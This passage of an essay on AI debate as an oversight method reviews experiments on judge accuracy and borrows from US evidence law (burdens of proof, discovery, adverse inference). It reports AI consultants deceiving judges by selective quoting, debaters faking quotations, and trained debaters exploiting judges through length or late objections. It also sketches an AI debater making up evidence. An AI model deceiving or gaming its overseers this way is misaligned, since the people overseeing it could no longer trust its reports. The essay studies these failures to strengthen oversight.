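Asking for the words between two numbered places works because the judge knows that those words exist and that the consultant has them. Failing to produce them would have been strong evidence that the consultant was hiding something, whereas failing to produce "any evidence for the other side" would not. Experienced participants recommended the technique and suggested asking for randomly chosen stretches. But Michael and colleagues chose this transcript by hand and call its success atypical. The technique would also be harder to use on a company's complete files than on a short story, because the judge would have little idea where to look.

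The quotation limit can also leave gaps that a judge might mistake for concealment. In the "Cool War" debate, the judge asked a debater for a passage too long to quote in one turn, and the debater could supply only parts of it.

### How accurate the judges were

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. Judges reported probabilities and earned a score based on the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

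Khan and colleagues used only AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo, and had both AI models and people judge the debates. They recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a test phase. Each debate had three rounds, and arguments were limited to 150 words for debaters and 300 for consultants. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model playing the judge rated most convincing.

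| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AI model | 76% | 54% |

Without help, people in Khan and colleagues' study answered 60% of questions correctly, and AI judges answered 48% correctly. An AI judge that could read the whole story got 92.5%. So debate recovered much of the accuracy that AI judges lost by not seeing the text, while consultancy recovered very little.

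The second row is the exception, and it probably reflects GPT-4's limitations more than those of debate. GPT-4 debaters used only about a quarter of their quotation allowance, and 35% of what they quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. An opponent who has the whole story but doesn't search it gives the judge little protection, and the judge can infer little from that opponent's silence. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. They were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

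As Khan and colleagues picked more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The added persuasiveness helped honest debaters more than dishonest ones, but in consultancy it mostly helped dishonest consultants. Letting human judges ask questions during a debate did not change their accuracy.

### Where the mistakes came from

Both teams labelled the causes of the wrong verdicts, often giving a case more than one label. Michael and colleagues found that concealed evidence played a part in 52% of errors with human consultants, but this was only about 13 out of 25 cases. Khan and colleagues, with far more judgments, found the same problem in 74% of their consultancy errors. The consultant quoted passages that made the wrong answer plausible and avoided the ones that would disprove it.

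In debates, the usual problem was that the honest debater failed to use the evidence, which contributed to 46% of errors in Michael and colleagues' debates and 67% in Khan and colleagues'. Often the story contained a line that would have settled the matter, but the honest debater never quoted it. That debater had no wish to hide the line, so a judge who treated every unquoted passage as concealment would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

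Khan and colleagues also identified debates in which no such line existed. In 26% of debate errors, quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer, and in 14% the answer required large inferences beyond the text. In these debates, an honest debater who has read the whole story still has no decisive quotation to show. The judge, who has not read the story, can't easily tell whether the debater overlooked one or none exists.

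A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after one round. Both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can answer the other until the second round. One judge rejected an honest debater after the openings, complaining of weak evidence and assuming there was unlikely to be more. An opponent's silence can support a claim only after the opponent has had a turn to reply. Another 8% came from judges who ended the debate immediately after changing their minds, which also left no time for an answer.

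### How judges treat unverified quotations

Debaters can also paraphrase the story or copy out passages without verification. These are unrevealed evidence, since the judge has only the debater's word for what the story contains. The judge in the "Cool War" consultancy tolerated unverified passages for several turns, then refused to accept any more, even if that slowed the session. Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

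AI judges were less dependable. Khan and colleagues told them to trust only verified quotations, and the software labelled the others as unverified, but some AI judges still believed the unverified ones. The researchers call this sycophancy and revised the instructions to reduce it. Weaker AI debaters were more likely to produce fake quotations, while stronger ones relied on longer, verified passages.

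That instruction is the closest these experiments come to penalizing missing evidence, and the penalty is mild. A judge who follows it gives an unverified quotation no weight but doesn't count it against the debater. The instruction doesn't cover a debater who quotes nothing on an important point. Michael and colleagues only asked their judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. They suggest that future judges might announce stricter rules in advance, such as a maximum penalty for lies or a requirement to answer every claim, but they did not test those rules.

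They also describe a fallback for judges who don't trust the debaters' skill: deciding a debate only when one side has positively proved its case. This would protect the judge when a careless opponent misses the decisive line. But it would give up the main attraction of the original proposal, that a claim can stand because nobody could refute it.

### When the judge can read everything

When the judge can't see the story, the opponent can easily help by revealing passages from it. If debate's benefit came entirely from revealing hidden passages, it would help little with a mathematical proof or a computer program that the judge can already read in full.

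In earlier QuALITY experiments, Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges skim the story for 90 seconds and then showed them debates of one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges learned more from skimming than from the debaters' snippets, though they point out that the debates were also shorter and the judges could not ask questions.

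*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the question more broadly, on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models served as judges. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool verified their quotations. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the debaters and the judge saw the same material.

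When judges couldn't see the article, all but the weakest, Gemma 7B, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone. Judges were most accurate when given the article. On tasks without a hidden article, debate still beat consultancy but had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. On the text-only tasks, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain could have been chance, and Gemini 1.5 Pro became less accurate when judging debates between copies of itself.

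Debate's lead over consultancy again depended partly on consultants being made to lie. When Kenton and colleagues considered only cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have given anyway, the consultant was right on 88% of the hidden-article questions. Judges were then more accurate with a consultant than with a debate in which one side had chosen its answer in the same way. Trusting the consultant worked well because it was usually right, but when it was wrong, judges did much better with an opponent present. These cases matter most in training, since a judge who approves the consultant's mistakes teaches the model to repeat them.

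### Code and logic in 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's 2026 experiments come closer to a real test of debate without hidden evidence, because the judge saw the whole problem and the proposed solution. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Debate beat open consultancy for three of five pairings of debater and judge.

For the three successful pairings, the judge's score rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. The share of these that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. A critic might, for example, give an input on which the program fails for the judge to work through. The fault was already in the material the judge had,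 so the critic was showing the judge where to look rather than revealing anything hidden.

Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed the later rounds of argument. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first assessment. In the exchange about Evelyn and Perat, by contrast, the second round was essential because B could not continue A's quotations until A had chosen them.

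In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked solutions less often when a critic took part, by tens of percentage points. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input and the judge doesn't check, the judge is in much the same position as one who can't see the program.

These gains contradict the weak results of 2024 less directly than they might seem to. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the judge hears only one side, whereas the discouraging comparison in Kenton and colleagues' experiments was with a judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy in both studies. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that the critic must be better than the judge and the judge must check the critic, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

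The experiments suggest that debate can work without hidden evidence but works more easily with it. When part of the text is hidden from the judge, a debater can quote the line that follows an opponent's quotation, which the judge can verify at a glance but could not have found alone. When the judge already has all the evidence, the debater must notice something the judge missed, and the judge must be able and willing to confirm it.

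### Debaters trained to win

Most of these experiments prompted existing models to debate without training them to do so. Debate is meant to be a training method, so how models argue after being rewarded for winning matters more. Choosing the best of several candidate arguments is an easier substitute for such training, and its results have been mixed. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters used the best of 16 arguments. Kenton and colleagues, using the best of four in 2024, found no significant gain in accuracy, and stronger debaters helped their judges only slightly.

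Training models to debate looks more promising. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues reported that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained through self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself. According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge and raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The critics in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiments also exploited their judge, winning through length.

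In these mathematics experiments, debaters learned during training to exploit weaknesses in how the judge read arguments. Verified quotations would not have prevented this. If a judge gives too much weight to long answers, a debater with genuine evidence can win by writing at length, and will learn to do so in training.

### Two studies of judges from October 2026

Carro and colleagues asked whether a debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. They prepared 100 questions, each with two possible answers, on ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. They chose the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The judges knew less than the debaters, but no passage was hidden from them.

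The improvement among human judges is encouraging mainly because accuracy rose at all. After a debate, they still chose the wrong one of two answers more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on a related question that the debate had not covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Combining AI judges did not significantly improve results, even when more judges were added. When similar models discussed a case, correct minorities switched to the wrong answer more often than incorrect minorities switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied panels. Together with the mixed results for single AI judges, these findings make automated judging look considerably riskier than human judging, at least on questions that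 no quotation can settle.

Liu and colleagues, who found that rewritten speeches swayed verdicts, used detective stories that their judges had not read. Each debater opened with true facts chosen to favour its side, and neither could invent facts. In the final speeches, debaters could reinterpret evidence already mentioned but could not introduce more. So if one side misled the judge by omitting a fact from its main argument, the other side could not supply that fact in its rebuttal. Michael and colleagues' debaters could quote a new line in any round, which is how B corrected A's account of the probe.

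Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side's speeches the researchers had rewritten. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so part of that gap may come from two of the stories being easier than the other two.

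After giving a verdict, 242 of the 369 participants explained it. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as a suspect's motive or opportunity. Liu and colleagues think it is worth testing whether directing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate, but they caution that their result does not show it would. Nobody assigned participants to focus on one kind of evidence. People who read more carefully may have been more likely both to notice a physical clue and to find the culprit, and some stories may have contained better clues. An instruction to look for physical evidence could also backfire if a debater had selected the clues, because a genuine footprint can point to the wrong suspect when the judge never hears about a second set of footprints.

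## Court rules on what a party must show

Courts have detailed rules for what happens when a party presents too little evidence, while judges in the debate experiments had almost none. The court rules start by separating two duties. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence for the court to consider an issue at all. A party with the burden of persuasion must convince the fact-finder, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

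Suppose a cyclist sues a driver for running a red light. If the cyclist offers no evidence about the light, the judge can end the case without sending it to a jury, because the cyclist has not met the burden of production. If the cyclist swears that the light was red and the driver swears that it was green, the case can go to the jury. But if the jurors find the two equally believable, the cyclist still loses, because the cyclist has not met the burden of persuasion. The judge and jury can reach these results without deciding whether the cyclist is hiding something.

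### Ending a case for lack of evidence

US federal courts enforce the burden of production before trial mainly through summary judgment, under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 56. In summary judgment, a judge decides all or part of a case without a trial because the parties have no real dispute of fact. The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Celotex Corp. v. Catrett* (1986). Catrett had sued 15 companies over the death of her husband, which she blamed on asbestos in their products. One of them, Celotex, asked for summary judgment without offering any evidence of its own. It pointed out that she had named no witnesses to her husband's exposure to its asbestos when it asked for them in writing.

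Catrett produced three documents: testimony her husband had given before he died, a letter from an official at a company he had worked for, and a letter from an insurer. All three suggested that he had been exposed to Celotex's asbestos in Chicago in 1970 and 1971. Celotex replied that they were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true, which courts often refuse to admit. The trial court ruled for Celotex. An appeals court reversed the ruling because Celotex had offered no evidence that he hadn't been exposed.

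The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's reasoning by five votes to four. Catrett would have to prove exposure at trial, so Celotex only had to point out that she had no evidence of it. She then had to go beyond her allegations and identify specific facts, though her evidence didn't have to be in a form that a court would admit at trial. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether her three documents were enough.

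Justice White stressed in a separate opinion in *Celotex* that it is not enough for a party to announce that its opponent has no evidence. He also wrote that a plaintiff need not reveal any witnesses or evidence until the discovery rules or a court order require it. Justice Brennan, who dissented, accepted the majority's account of the law but thought Celotex had ignored evidence it already knew about, including a former supervisor whom Catrett meant to call as a witness. In Brennan's view, a party that says the record contains no evidence must go through the record and address any evidence in it.

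The other side must also have had enough time to gather evidence. According to Florida Justice's summary of the current rule, a party that cannot yet present essential facts can explain why in a sworn statement, and the court can postpone its decision or allow more discovery.

Rule 50 serves a similar purpose during a trial. Once a party has presented its evidence on an issue, the judge can decide the issue against it if a reasonable jury would not have enough evidence to find in its favour, according to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 50*.

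This holds no matter why the evidence is missing. Catrett could have lost because nobody had recorded whose asbestos her husband handled, or because she was hiding a letter that hurt her case. Either way, the court would have concluded only that she had not shown exposure. An adverse inference goes further by treating the missing evidence as a reason to believe the claim is false.

### One burden moves and the other stays

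Sometimes one party's evidence obliges the other to respond. For example, once a sender proves posting a properly addressed and stamped letter, courts presume that it arrived. The recipient must then produce evidence that it didn't, but the sender still has to persuade the jury that it did, as Crushendo's study guide *FRE 301 Presumptions* explains. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a presumption in a civil case generally moves the burden of production to the party it works against but leaves the burden of persuasion where it was.

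In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to a claim of racial discrimination. Melvin Hicks, a shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, showed that he was Black, that he was qualified, that his employer had demoted and then fired him, and that a white man had eventually filled his post. Those four facts created a presumption of discrimination. The employer answered with evidence that Hicks had repeatedly and seriously broken workplace rules.

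| Stage | Who must produce evidence | Who must persuade | If that side produces nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hicks opens his case | Hicks | Hicks | Hicks loses |
| Hicks has established the four facts | the employer | Hicks | Hicks wins |
| The employer has given evidence of a lawful reason | neither | Hicks | the fact-finder weighs all the evidence |

The trial judge didn't believe the employer. Other staff had done worse and been punished less, and a supervisor had deliberately provoked the final argument with Hicks. But the judge also thought the campaign against Hicks might have been personal rather than racial, so Hicks lost. The appeals court held that he should have won automatically once he had discredited the employer's reasons, because the employer was then in the same position as if it had given none.

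The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, again by five votes to four. To decide whether a party has met its burden of production, a court assumes the party's evidence is true and asks only whether it could support a finding in that party's favour. The fact-finder decides later whether to believe it. The employer had removed the presumption by producing evidence of a lawful reason, even though the judge later rejected that reason. The fact-finder could still treat a false reason as a sign of discrimination and find for Hicks without further proof, but did not have to.

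So giving a false reason had left the employer better off than silence would have. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, accepted this and observed that court procedure often has the same effect. A defendant who ignores a lawsuit loses by default, while one who answers with lies gets a hearing. He wrote that "perjury may purchase the defendant a chance at the factfinder", though it also risks punishment.

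The framework used in the case is still in force but has powerful critics. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), Justice Thomas wrote in 2025 that it still confused courts after 50 years and that he would consider abolishing it. Later that year the Supreme Court declined to hear a direct challenge to it. Other critics worry that judges sort evidence to fit the framework and ignore evidence that doesn't fit.

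### Better access, and the trouble with proving a negative

Courts sometimes place a burden on the side with better access to the facts. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hicks*, the employer knew why it had dismissed Hicks, who could only guess. An earlier decision discussed in the case explains that requiring an employer to state its reasons clearly gives the employee a fair chance to rebut them. An employer that gives no reason can lose, so it cannot gain by withholding its explanation.

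The usual objection is that this can force a party to prove a negative. The appeals court in *Celotex* would have required the company to show that Louis Catrett had never been exposed to its asbestos. That might have meant accounting for every place he had worked, while his widow needed evidence about only one. Complete records can make a negative easy to prove (a full log can show that no test failed), but a company rarely has them for someone else's working life.

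The dissenting justices in *Hicks* complained of the same problem on the employee's side. Even after disproving the employer's stated reasons, Hicks might have to disprove every other lawful reason a judge could find in the evidence, such as the personal grudge the trial judge suggested. The majority replied that the law punishes discrimination, not unconvincing explanations, and that an employer's lie does not prove the employee's theory.

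A party may also have less access to evidence than it seems to. Scalia imagined a company whose hiring manager rejects an applicant and then loses his own job before trial. The company seems to hold the explanation, but it may have to get it from a hostile former employee. Separating the burdens makes this problem less serious, because the company only has to produce some evidence of a lawful reason. It does not have to convince anyone that the reason is true, or prove that nobody there was prejudiced.

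### The rest of a partly quoted statement

A party can meet its burden of production with evidence that is genuine but misleading. Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the rule of completeness, addresses one common form of this. When a party introduces all or part of a statement, the opponent can require the immediate introduction of any other part, or any related statement, that the fact-finder should in fairness consider with it.

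The Legal Intelligencer's *Use Rule 106 to Your Advantage* (2023) points out that the opponent may interrupt and offer the rest of a statement as soon as the misleading part comes in, no matter who is questioning the witness. In the reading experiments, a debater had to wait for the next round, and by then the misleading quotation about Perat's probe had already swayed the judge. Under Rule 106, the opponent could have asked for the next line to appear with the quotation.

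Until December 2023, Rule 106 covered only written and recorded statements, and courts disagreed about whether a hearsay objection could keep out the rest of a partly quoted statement. The amended rule also covers unrecorded speech and lets the rest in despite a hearsay objection (John Marshall Law School, 2023). Some courts had already rejected such objections, reasoning that a party who quotes misleadingly gives up the right to object to the correction, according to a committee report reproduced by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025). The opponent still has to prove that the missing words exist. Erin Antrim notes that a party completing an unrecorded conversation needs admissible evidence of what someone said in it.

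### A safety test that the judge has not seen

Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether a hospital should let an AI system check its prescriptions. Alice says the system is safe, citing a test in which it caught 990 of 1,000 planted errors, but she does not show the report. Bob says the system is unsafe. The debate's designers gave Alice the burden of persuasion because approving an unsafe system would be worse than delaying a safe one.

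Alice's sentence about the test is an allegation. To meet the burden of production, she must show enough of the report that the judge, taking it as true, could find the system safe. That would include what the test measured, which prescriptions it used and how the system did on them. If Bob thinks the report is inaccurate or the test badly designed, he can say so afterwards, when the judge weighs the evidence.

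If Alice shows nothing, Bob can point out that the transcript contains no test results. He doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous, but he must answer any other evidence Alice has offered. The judge should give her a chance to produce the report or explain why she cannot. If she still produces nothing, the judge disregards the test, and if it was her only evidence, she loses. The judge doesn't need to conclude that the system did badly in the test.

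This rule can give a different verdict from the odds rule for silence. Suppose the judge began 90% confident that the system was safe, and there was a 60% chance that confidentiality would stop Alice from showing a good report. On the assumptions used earlier for the test log, her silence should lower the judge's confidence only to about 85%. A court would still rule against her, because a judge's initial confidence does not count as evidence. In a single debate, the court's approach ignores useful information. Over many rounds of training, though, it rewards debaters for showing their evidence, whereas a judge who ruled for Alice on an 85% belief would reward her for showing nothing.

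The court's approach works well when Alice is holding back a report, since she can avoid losing by showing it. If the report is confidential, or nobody can run a realistic test, she loses however safe the system is. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to approve an untested system. But the approach would be a poor way to find out whether the system is safe, so the judge should describe the result as "not shown" rather than "unsafe".

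If Bob had the burden of persuasion, Alice could gain by keeping quiet. To counter this, designers could borrow the presumption from *Hicks*. If Bob showed, say, three real prescriptions on which the system had missed a dangerous dose, the judge would presume that the system was unsafe until Alice produced test results. Bob would still have to persuade the judge after that, but he could use the results to do it.

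This arrangement is riskier with AI debaters than with employers. If any plausible document removes the presumption, a debater that can make one up in seconds has little reason to admit that it has none. Employers who lie in court risk prosecution, but an AI debater risks only whatever penalty its designers have built into its reward, and they can apply that penalty only if they catch the lie. Software that verifies quotations would help if it checks them against the hospital's own files and not a copy supplied by Alice.

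Suppose Alice does quote the report's sentence about the 990 errors. According to the next sentence, the testers left out 200 prescriptions for children, on which the system caught only 120 errors. Bob can demand that sentence at once. With those prescriptions included, the system caught 1,110 of 1,200 errors, so its success rate falls from 99% to 92.5%. Its success rate for children alone is 60%.

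Bob can ask for the sentence only if he has read it or has reason to suspect it exists. Rule 106 also applies only after Alice has introduced something. She can avoid the rule by quoting nothing, but then she fails to meet her burden of production. Alice could instead show one favorable report in full and never mention a second test that went badly. She would meet her burden without quoting anything out of context, and Bob would need discovery to learn about the second test.

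### O'Keefe's proposal to borrow from evidence law

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer working on AI policy, proposed using evidence law as a model for AI debate. Courts, like the designers of debate, rely on human fact-finders to settle high-stakes arguments between opponents who want to win, and courts have had a long time to learn which arguments mislead people. US courts admit relevant evidence by default, though most of evidence law consists of exceptions to this rule. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable.

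O'Keefe traces many of these exceptions to the fallibility of fact-finders. A court can exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading or confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value. Other rules restrict hearsay, attacks on a witness's religious beliefs, and the use of someone's character to prove what they did on a particular day. Researchers could use these rules to help identify arguments that might mislead the judge in an AI debate. They could then train debaters not to make such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees them.

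The proposal covers admissibility and misleading evidence but not discovery or adverse inference, so it offers little help with a safety test that Alice never shows. A mediator would also create another way for evidence to go missing. In the digit game, the ban on revealing black pixels kept honest debaters from using their best evidence. If a mediator removed Bob's strongest point without telling the judge, the judge might take his apparent silence as a concession. This problem is worse in courts, which try to keep jurors from even suspecting that excluded evidence exists. An AI judge could at least know what kinds of material the mediator removes and draw no conclusion from its absence.

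One reader replied that the rules of evidence may have evolved to serve the legal system's purposes, which differ from finding the truth, and that the people who changed them may have been wrong about what misleads juries. O'Keefe answered that the rules mainly aim at truth, and that the law pursues its other goals mostly through other means, such as time limits on lawsuits. He acknowledged a few exceptions, such as the rule that protects what people tell their lawyers, but noted that courts interpret them narrowly.

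The Federal Rules of Evidence support the objection more than that answer suggests. Their stated purpose includes not only truth but also fairness and avoiding unjustified expense and delay. Rule 407 stops a plaintiff from using a company's later repairs to prove that its product was defective. A common justification is that companies might otherwise put off making repairs. In the hospital debate, the same rule would stop Bob from arguing that the developer had quietly patched the system after the test. Yet a judge who only wants to know whether the original system was safe should hear about the patch. O'Keefe's proposal therefore works better as a list of candidate rules to test than as a ready-made code.

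### Rules from debate tournaments

A May 2026 proposal, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, draws on student competitions instead. It responds to training experiments in which AI critics learned to save their best objection for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. In American policy debate, each speaker first gives a "constructive" speech of eight or nine minutes and later a shorter rebuttal, which may not contain new arguments. After each constructive speech, the other team can question the speaker, including to expose bad citations. The side arguing for the proposition has the burden of proof and speaks last.

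People who had debated competitively and now work on AI debate replied to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. David Africa warned that extra roles and rules could weaken the benefit of self-play. Ethan Elasky, who ran the 2026 coding and logic experiments with Nakasako and Goyal, thought tournaments were more useful as a warning, because debaters in the most competitive formats have adapted so thoroughly to the rules that they often don't discuss the set topic at all. He also pointed out that AI debate is meant for arguments too large for anyone to lay out in full, so requiring each side to present its whole case at the start would limit debate to much smaller questions.

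Elasky suggested ways to stop debaters from holding back their best point. One, from earlier work by Barnes and Christiano, lets a debater give up some of its reward for another round, so that it can answer a last-minute objection. Another requires every argument to appear either in the first speech or in direct response to something new, so Bob could not wait until his closing statement to point out an obvious flaw in Alice's safety test.

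The allowance for direct responses is important. If Alice first quoted the report in the previous turn, a complete ban on new facts in the final speech, like the one in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, would stop Bob from quoting the sentence about children. Elasky's version would let him quote it because he would be answering something new.

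## Discovery duties and adverse inference in court

In the hospital debate, Alice could meet her burden of production with one favourable report and withhold an unfavourable one. Courts address this through discovery, which requires parties to hand over relevant material before trial, and through the adverse inference.

### The jewel that nobody produced

An early example of adverse inference is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), decided by the Court of King's Bench. A chimney sweep had found a jewel and taken it to a jeweller's shop, where an apprentice removed the stone from its socket. The shop refused to return the stone, and the sweep sued. Nobody in court could say what the stone was worth, because the jeweller had kept it. Several dealers testified to the price of the finest stone that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to award that price unless the jeweller produced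 the stone and showed it was of lower quality.

Suppose that stones of the right size ranged from £10 to £100 and were worth £40 on average. If the jury had awarded the average, a jeweller with a £100 stone would have saved £60 by hiding it. Under the court's rule, hiding the stone costs £100 whatever it is worth, so a jeweller with any cheaper stone does better to show it. (Economists call the resulting pressure on every holder of evidence "unravelling".)

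The rule can make a defendant pay too much, since a jeweller who has honestly lost a £10 stone still pays £100. In *Armory* that risk fell on a man who had no right to keep the stone, so the court had little reason to worry about it.

One modern summary of *Armory v Delamirie* links the ruling to an old Latin maxim that courts presume everything against a person who destroys evidence. The jeweller may instead have kept the stone hidden throughout the trial. This difference did not affect the sweep's award, but modern US rules treat hidden and destroyed evidence quite differently.

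### The wife who stayed outside the courtroom

The U.S. Supreme Court stated a similar rule for witnesses in *Graves v. United States* (1893). If a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce a witness who could explain what happened, but does not, the court presumes that the testimony would have been unfavourable. The justices refused to apply the rule in *Graves* itself.

The prosecution argued that Graves had travelled through the Indian Territory with his wife, his children and another man, and had murdered that man. Graves said he had been at least a hundred miles away in Arkansas. His wife was in town during the trial but did not come into the courtroom. The prosecutor told the jury that she should have sat beside her husband so that the witnesses could say whether she was the woman they had seen on the journey.

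At the time, the law did not allow a wife to testify for or against her husband. Graves therefore had no duty to bring his wife to court, and the Court overturned his conviction. It feared that jurors would think he had kept her away because her evidence would have damaged him.

Justice Brewer dissented. He thought Graves's wife could serve as evidence without testifying, because the witnesses only needed to look at her. He compared her to a knife that a witness had once noticed in the defendant's possession. If somebody had seen the defendant with a similar knife on the morning of the trial, jurors could fairly wonder why he did not produce it. Brewer accepted that Graves's wife might have been ill or have fallen out with her husband, but he thought the jury could weigh those possibilities. The majority and Brewer largely agreed about the rule but disagreed about whether Graves could have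 been expected to produce this evidence.

### Four conditions

The case suggests four conditions for an adverse inference, which also apply to Alice's missing test report:

- **Control.** Alice has the report or can get it, and Bob cannot get it just as easily.
- **Relevance.** The report would help to settle whether the system is safe.
- **Expectation.** A debater with a good report would normally show it at this point. In *Graves*, the Court said that a defendant does not have to anticipate every fact the government may want to prove.
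- **No innocent explanation.** No rule, illness, accident or similar obstacle accounts for the absence.

Under the odds rule, Alice's silence counts against her only if a debater with a good report would probably have shown it. This is why control, expectation and the lack of an innocent explanation matter. Relevance determines whether the judge could learn anything about the system's safety from a bad report.

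Courts have also been reluctant to accept the inference in place of proof. Brewer cited a Massachusetts case in which the defendant had not called his son, who worked for him and could probably have explained some of the suspicious facts. The court let the jury give the omission "some weight", but only because the prosecution already had other evidence of guilt. Similarly, Bob cannot win just by asserting that Alice must have a second report, because he needs a reason to think it exists.

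### What parties must hand over

In US federal civil cases, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure first requires each side to disclose certain information without waiting for a discovery request, including the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case. This duty doesn't cover most evidence that would hurt a party's own case, because the party doesn't plan to use it.

The damaging evidence comes out mainly through requests. Each side can demand documents, put written questions to the other, and question witnesses under oath before trial. Bob could ask for every test report on the prescription system, and Alice would have to hand them all over, including the unfavorable ones. He would not need to know beforehand that a second test had been run, which is the main advantage of discovery over the rule of completeness.

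Material requested in discovery must be relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". To judge proportionality, a court considers how much is at stake, what resources the parties have, which party has better access to the information, and whether the likely benefit justifies the cost. Parties can still withhold privileged material, such as confidential legal advice.

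Rule 37(c)(1) penalises a party that fails to disclose evidence as Rule 26 requires. The party generally cannot use that evidence later, unless the failure was harmless or the party had a good justification. In a debate, a similar rule would stop Alice from producing a favourable report for the first time in her final statement.

Excluding the bad report would not penalize Alice, because she never wanted the judge to see it. Rule 37(b) therefore lets the court go further when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. The court can treat a disputed fact as established, stop the party from contesting a claim, or even decide the whole case against it.

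### Deleted electronic records

The rules restrict adverse inferences more tightly when the evidence no longer exists. Before December 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about how culpable a party had to be before a jury could infer that lost records would have hurt that party's case.

The most demanding standard for record-keepers came from *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002). Residential Funding had failed to retrieve emails from its backup tapes in time for trial. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that negligence could be enough for an adverse inference if the missing material was also relevant. It reasoned that each party should bear the risk of its own negligence, because a careless loss harms the other side as much as a deliberate one.

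Rule 37(e), rewritten in 2015, rejects that standard for electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. But the judge may presume that the information was unfavourable, or tell jurors that they may do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it.

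The rule's drafters reasoned that people who destroy evidence on purpose usually do so because it would hurt them. A careless company could just as easily lose emails that would have helped it, so its carelessness is not evidence of what they contained. The drafters also worried that companies were keeping enormous quantities of data at great expense because they feared a penalty if anything went missing.

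Their argument is sound when everyone knows that the loss was an accident, but weaker when nobody knows the cause. Suppose accidents destroy 10% of test logs, whether the tests passed or failed, and a developer deliberately deletes 20% of the failing logs that survive. A log then goes missing 10% of the time if the tests passed and 28% of the time if they failed. A judge who was 50% confident that the tests passed should be about 26% confident after learning that the log is missing. Proof that the loss was an accident would bring the judge back to 50%.

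Rule 37(e) doesn't allow the formal presumption on those facts, because it requires a finding of intent and a suspicion isn't enough. The judge can still let both sides tell the jury about the loss and argue over what it means. A party that wants the presumption has to prove intent, and the messages that would prove it may have been lost too, like the log.

| What the party did | Rule | Is intent required? | What the court can do |
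|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to disclose evidence that it now wants to use | 37(c)(1) | No | Exclude the evidence |
| Disobeyed an order to produce evidence | 37(b) | Generally only for the harshest penalties | Treat facts as established, or end the case |
| Carelessly lost electronic records | 37(e)(1) | No | Repair the harm, but without presuming the worst |
| Deleted electronic records to keep them from the other side | 37(e)(2) | Yes | Presume that the records were unfavourable, or end the case |

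Designers of a debate can store every test log where neither debater can delete it, which is easier than any of these options. Courts cannot do the same, because a case reaches them only after most of the relevant records have been kept or lost.

### Prosecutors and silent defendants

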